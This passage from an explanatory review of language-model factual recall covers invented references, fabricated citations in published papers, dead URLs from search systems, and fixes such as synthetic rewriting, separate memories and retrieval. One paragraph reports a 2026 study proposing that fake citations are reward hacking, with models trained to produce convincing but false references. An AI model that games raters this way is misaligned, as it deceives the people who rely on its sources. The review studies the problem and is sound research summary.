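| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% | 43% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% | 21% |

The last column divides the completely right references by all references, including invented ones. This share falls steadily as the disorders become less familiar. (The paper's abstract gives 20 correct references for body dysmorphic disorder, but its table gives 10.) Among the real references, errors were most common in DOIs, at 38%, followed by volume and page numbers at about 30%, and authors, titles and journals at about 15% each. This is close to the order that Niimi found, except for the better result for journals.

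The specialised reviews fit the pattern less neatly. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had a lower share of invented references than the general one, but it contained only 17 references, so the difference could easily be chance. Linardon and colleagues also generated only one review per prompt. Errors in a single response tend to occur together, so the evidence for a difference between the disorders is weaker than their statistical tests suggest.

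The request for 20 references may also have contributed. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A model that runs out of relevant papers may invent some to reach 20, even if it could correctly cite every real one. The study can't separate this effect from that of a lack of exposure.

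Overall, GPT-4o invented 20% of its references. An earlier study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), found rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4 across 42 varied topics. The two studies used different topics and prompts, so the similar figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not show that progress stopped.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) covers more models. Naser asked ten models, without search, for references in four fields and looked up the 69,557 results in three databases. His headline rates of invention range from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these are too high, because 58% of the references he classed as invented only just missed the required match with a real work. He had another model search the web for 75 of these near misses, and it found 71 to be real. Counting near misses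 as real gives rates from 9% for GPT-5 mini to 24% for Kimi K2.5, and 17% overall.

Several of Naser's results fit the link with exposure:

- All ten models invented more references when he asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The size of the gap is uncertain. He gives average rates of 74% and 55%, and both are well above the 42% that his strict rule yields for the whole set.
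- By the strict rule, the rate was 27% for artificial intelligence and 50% for structural engineering, a field with fewer freely available papers. Some of this difference may come from how well the databases cover each field.
- The real works that the models named had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields.

The high citation counts also show that models mostly suggest famous papers, so average rates understate the risk for anyone who needs obscure ones. Agreement between models is also a less reliable safeguard for obscure papers. The databases contained 96% of the titles that at least three models named, but only 17% of those that a single model named. Discarding the titles that only one model named would remove most inventions, but also the real papers that only one model had learned.

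*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes another cause. Developers train models to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and a false reference looks as convincing as a real one to a rater who does not check it. The study tests this by comparing versions of the same model before and after such training, including on real but little-cited papers. Both causes could operate together, with exposure affecting which references a model gets right and training affecting whether it offers one it does not know. Asking for references also matters, since Naser's models gave no formal references in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for any.

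### Invented references in published work

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*, reports 4,046 references to works that do not exist, spread over 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

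Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate a far higher total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, across papers in four large archives. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025, twice as many in one month as the Lancet letter reported for three years.

The number of papers explains only part of this. At the end of 2025, the rate in the Lancet letter was 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers, or about 1.3 per 10,000 references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 27 per 10,000 references, about 20 times as high.

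Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database assigns to each work it lists, and left out the other 23%. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the check could detect it only if its reference carried another work's identifier. Most invented references are therefore likely to be in the 23% they left out. Reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of the references the method flagged, but the team did not measure how many invented references it missed.

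Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked references with or without an identifier and estimated how many were invented, without trying to prove that any single one was. Some references had always failed to match a known title because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured this failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the later excess. If 1% of references failed to match before and 1.3% afterwards, the excess would be 0.3% of references. This method can miss false references that borrow a real title, and it can overcount if something else made references harder to match after 2022. The researchers also extended the trend from August to the end of the year to get the annual total, and their figures for PubMed Central come from a 10% sample.

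Neither study tests whether models invent more references about obscure subjects. A published paper does not show which references came from a model, how many the model suggested or how many the authors removed. Some invented references may not come from models. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report on the Lancet letter, describes signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

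How often published papers in a field contain invented references also depends on how much its researchers use models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found high rates in computer science, although the models Naser tested invented the fewest references about artificial intelligence. On arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references (r = 0.44).

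One result does suggest that exposure matters. When an invented reference in an arXiv paper named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A model filling in a missing author would probably choose a name it has seen often.

Lawyers have run into the same problem, since a legal citation also combines names, numbers and a date in a fixed form. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court penalised a lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Such incidents show the harm invented citations can do, but not how error rates differ between famous and obscure cases.

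### References from models with search

Many current systems can search the web before they answer instead of recalling references from their parameters, but they still sometimes give web addresses that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. The table shows five of the ten systems. The "deep research" systems run many searches and then write a long report.

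| System | Did not open | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Gemini's deep research reports contained an average of 113 web addresses, so a typical report had about 15 invented ones. Some of these may have belonged to real pages that disappeared before the archive could copy them. For GPT-4o, the archive had no copy of any address that failed to open. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did not copy these addresses from its search results.

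In a second test, they gave 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with search and all since replaced by newer versions. The results are weak evidence about the effect of rarity. The share of addresses that did not open was higher in theology (11.4%) than in business (5.4%), but Claude's worst field was healthcare and medicine (17.4%), a subject the web covers widely. These figures also include real pages that have since gone offline.

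When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests whether an address works, the share of confirmed dead addresses in the final answers fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did less well because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Automated checks could not determine the status of between 10% and 20% of the three models' addresses, mostly because websites block automated programs or require payment.

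A working link can still lead to the wrong source. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the invented references in the mental health reviews, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real but unrelated article.

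## More text about rare facts, and looking them up

If models get rare facts wrong because their training data contains too little about them, more text about those facts might help. Collecting more of the web is a poor way to get that text, because a new collection mostly covers the same subjects as the old ones. Developers can also write extra text about chosen facts, give the model a separate memory for them, or let it look them up.

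### Why another web collection adds little

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in several text collections. Questions with many relevant documents in one collection usually had many in the others. The rank correlations between the counts for ROOTS, the Pile, C4 and OpenWebText were 0.94 to 0.97, although each project had gathered its text independently. Correlations with Wikipedia were a little lower, at 0.87 to 0.91.

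Adding a similar collection therefore tends to multiply all the counts by about the same factor. Suppose a developer collects five times as much text, so that a fact with 10 relevant documents now has 50. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy rises ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, so its accuracy on such facts would rise by 10 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 7 points, from 25% to 32%. Kandpal and colleagues also expect only small gains from a fivefold increase.

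Even 7 points may be optimistic. In a larger corpus with the same mix, a rare fact appears more times, but the gap between exposures stays the same. If the learnability threshold proposed by Chang and colleagues exists, more text of this kind cannot help a model learn facts whose exposures are further apart than that threshold.

More varied sources could cover rare facts better. Kandpal and colleagues doubt this, but they compared only English collections, using questions mostly about well-covered facts, so their correlations are weak evidence about the rarest ones. Digitised parish records or Bengali newspapers might cover subjects that are scarce in all these collections.

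### Turning a few documents into many

A developer who knows which documents matter can have a language model write more text about them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with a method called EntiGraph, which has two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. For pairs and groups of three entities, it writes a passage about how they are related in that document.

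A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text can produce over 1,300 different passages.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals, which it could not consult. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the originals alone slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

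Rewriting adds no new facts, but it can connect those in the source. If a book names Anton Reiter's parish in one chapter and the parish's diocese in another, a new passage can state which diocese he worked in. The researchers' mathematical model of this process predicts that accuracy will eventually level off, because some facts do not follow from anything in the source.

GPT-4 Turbo is a stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so part of the gain may come from its better understanding of the books. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead had Llama 3.1 8B write its own study material. In Active Reading, the model suggests ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or asking itself questions, and then applies each suggestion to the document. The researchers trained the model on the results.

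The test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, with the relevant Wikipedia pages as the source. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, told about the type of test | 66.3% |

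Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its text was more varied, which fits the experiments with reworded biographies. Coverage of the answers doesn't explain the result, since in a sample of 100 questions, the Active Reading text contained slightly fewer of them than the generated questions and answers did.

The pages in this test made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and every question was about one of them. When the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many other pages, accuracy on the same questions fell substantially. They restored the accuracy by making each training update 30 times larger and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They do not know why the ordinary text helped.

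They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing 1 trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the original model. It beat a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (17.1%) and nearly matched the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%). On the better-known facts in TriviaQA, it improved only from 64.3% to 68.5%, far behind the larger Llama's 82.7%.

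The gain was much smaller than in the first test, although the full SimpleQA also includes questions that Wikipedia may not answer. Each article also got less new text, about 170,000 tokens compared with well over half a million words before. Matching the earlier amount for all of Wikipedia would take roughly 4 trillion words. Even the smaller version took a lot of compute, because the final training run covered 8 trillion tokens, over half the amount used to pretrain a well-known model of the same size.

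### Making common wrong answers less likely

Another approach is to weaken the wrong answers that compete with a rare fact. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, give the example of a text that mentions the red shoes of brand A 1,000 times more often than the blue shoes of brand B. A model may learn that shoes are red and answer "red" for both brands.

Their method has three steps:

1. They ask a pretrained model a set of factual questions and record its most likely answers.
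2. For each type of question, they collect the 20 most common wrong answers.
3. They pair the right answer to each question with five of these wrong ones, chosen at random, and train the model to prefer the right one. At the same time, they train it to predict the right answer in the ordinary way.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA before training, after training with each part of step 3 alone, and with both parts together.

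| Model | Before | Preference pairs only | Ordinary prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Training on preference pairs alone made all three models worse. This training rewards raising the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, which a model can do without making the right answer likely. If "Florence" has a probability of 0.1% and "Rome" has 20%, cutting "Rome" to 2% makes "Florence" ten times more likely relative to "Rome", but the model may then answer "Naples".

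The gains from the full method look large, but the models apparently trained on the same PopQA questions and answers used to test them. The results therefore show how well a model can memorise a list of answers, not whether it gets better at recalling other rare facts. Oddly, Llama 3 8B scored lower after ordinary training on the right answers, perhaps because the shared training settings did not suit it.

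A longer list was harder to learn. Qwen3 4B improved by 25 points on PopQA, which had 12,500 questions, but by only 12 points on EntityQuestions, which had about 175,000. Liu, Lv and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability, but the model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

They also present one case as evidence that the model had a latent memory of the answer. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among 50 candidates. This evidence is weak because the answer contains the name in the question, and the model gave it a probability of about 6 in 10³³.

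### A separate memory for rare facts

Ordinary training uses the same parameters for every subject, so text about one subject can overwrite facts about another. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tried to prevent this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) by storing specialised knowledge in a separate bank of parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until the fourth level had 65,536 groups. Each group at the levels in use has its own block of memory parameters.

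For each question, a program finds the closest group at each level and attaches the matching blocks to a small main model. During training, only documents on similar topics change a block, so text about football doesn't alter a block on rare metals.

One test asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the fifth of elements that appeared least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it. This group has only about 24 elements, so the model went from roughly 4 correct answers to 20. Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained on a more carefully chosen mix of text, got 96.6% of all the elements right without added memory, so the task does not require it.

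The version with memory had also trained on twice as much text. A comparison using a 410-million-parameter model removes this advantage. After 2.2 trillion tokens of training, the model averaged 41.1% without the memory and 45.9% with it on seven tests that require more specific knowledge. The memory added only about 12% to the parameters used for each question, so answering took nearly the same computation, but the full memory bank had 12.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the main model.

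In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) also kept total size equal. Their Engram memory uses the last two or three tokens to find rows in a large table of learned numbers. The model adds these numbers to its internal state, giving them less weight if they don't suit the context. This can save work on familiar names. Without such a table, a model may need about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person rather than a country.

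The researchers, most of them at DeepSeek, compared Engram with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Each model in the table trained on 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion parameters | With Engram, 26.7 billion | With a larger Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
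| BBH | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size and computation, the memory improved reasoning by 5 points but hardly changed accuracy on the mostly obscure facts in PopQA. This is probably because a model can recognise a name without knowing a fact about it, and it still had to learn the fact from the same few exposures. The larger table added about 2 points on PopQA. The extra parameters alone could explain that gain, since by Li's fitted line a model with 1.5 times the parameters should gain about 2.7 points on his questions.

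A table like this needs far fewer computing resources to run than the same number of ordinary parameters. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's main memory, outside the graphics processor, which slowed the model by less than 3%. The main argument for using separate memories for rare facts is therefore that they make a larger store practical.

### Looking the fact up

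With *retrieval*, the model doesn't need to have stored a fact. A search program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. They gave GPT-Neo models the three best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs for each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy improved regardless of how many relevant documents were in the training data. It improved most for questions with few such documents, and the models no longer did especially badly on them.

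In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave models a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph with each question. With that paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the much larger davinci-003, working from memory, on the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects. But retrieval could make large models worse on popular subjects, because a misleading paragraph sometimes made them miss questions they could answer correctly from memory.

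They therefore proposed *adaptive retrieval*, in which the system searches only when the subject's page views are below a threshold. These invented figures show how it works, with an equal number of questions in each band:

| Monthly page views | Right from memory | Right with retrieval | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 15% | 40% | Search |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20% | 42% | Search |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 35% | 45% | Search |
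| Over 10,000 | 60% | 50% | Memory |
| Average | 32.5% | 44.3% | 46.8% |

The adaptive system is more accurate than one that always searches, and it skips a quarter of the searches. In the real tests, the method improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. However, with a threshold based on page views, the model would answer the question about Dante's guild from memory, because his page gets many views.

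In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the relevant Wikipedia pages for the SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 65.9%, about the same as after the best Active Reading. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 90.6% with the pages. The models didn't have to find the pages themselves, but Lin and colleagues note that modern retrieval systems reportedly come close to these figures.

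A model can answer wrongly even when a search finds the right article. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the search placed a passage from the right article among the top eight for 99.6% of questions, but Llama 3 8B answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4, given the whole article, answered 86.1% correctly. Search was unusually easy here because each question named the article and its author, but many questions required careful reading.

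### Where search fails on rare subjects

Search also depends on how much text there is about a subject. Kandpal and colleagues found that BM25 was somewhat less likely to find a paragraph with the answer when the question had few relevant documents. If only one page states a fact, a search program has only one chance to match the wording of the question.

These tests overstate how well retrieval would work for the most obscure subjects, because the program searched Wikipedia, which contained most of the answers. No search will find the parish history that mentions Anton Reiter if nobody has put it online. This may be why, in *WildHallucinations*, models with web search still made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page than about subjects with one.

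Shared names can cause errors in search, just as they do in a model. A search for the country that Pierre is in, for example, will probably return pages about people called Pierre before pages about the city. The model may then give a wrong answer and cite a real source for it. Readers will find that error harder to spot than an invented answer with no source. It is unclear how often this happens.

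A larger collection does not necessarily help either. Pouransari and colleagues compared their memory with retrieval, using the same program to match questions to topics or documents. The table shows the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the seven knowledge tests.

| Added to the model | Average accuracy | Computation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 1 × | None |
| Retrieval from the web training text | 46.1% | 2.3 × | 70 TB |
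| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 49.2% | 1.7 × | 21 GB |
| Separate memory | 52.4% | 1.1 × | 42 GB |

Searching the huge web collection slightly lowered accuracy, probably because many of its pages are low-quality. But the comparison put retrieval at a disadvantage, because the models weren't trained to follow instructions, the search was basic, and some of the tests measure everyday reasoning, which a retrieved page can't help with much.

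### What developers need to know in advance

These methods also differ in how much a developer has to know about future questions.

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More web text | Nothing | Much more training for a small gain |
| Rewriting | The documents that matter | Writing and training on hundreds of times more text |
| PretrainRL | The questions and their right answers | Further training and some risk to other abilities |
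| Separate memory | Nothing about the questions | Storage for a large bank of parameters |
| Retrieval | A collection that contains the answer | A search and a longer prompt for each question |

PretrainRL requires the most, including a reliable list of questions and answers. A developer who already has such a list could instead store it in a database and let the model search it, without retraining anything. The list would also be easier to correct when a fact changes.

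Rewriting makes more sense for a hospital or company that has a fixed set of documents and expects many questions about them. The model learns the documents once, whereas retrieval adds a search and extra reading to every question. But to prepare a model this way for an unpredictable question about a village organist, the developer would have had to choose the right parish history before anyone asked. With retrieval, the system can look for the page after the question arrives, which works as long as the page exists and the search finds it.

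Developers can also combine the methods. Llama 3 8B answered 60.4% of the questions from Yang and colleagues correctly with retrieval alone, and 62.6% after also training on the EntiGraph text. The 410-million-parameter model of Pouransari and colleagues scored 41.6% with Wikipedia retrieval alone, 44.5% with the separate memory alone, and 45.7% with both.
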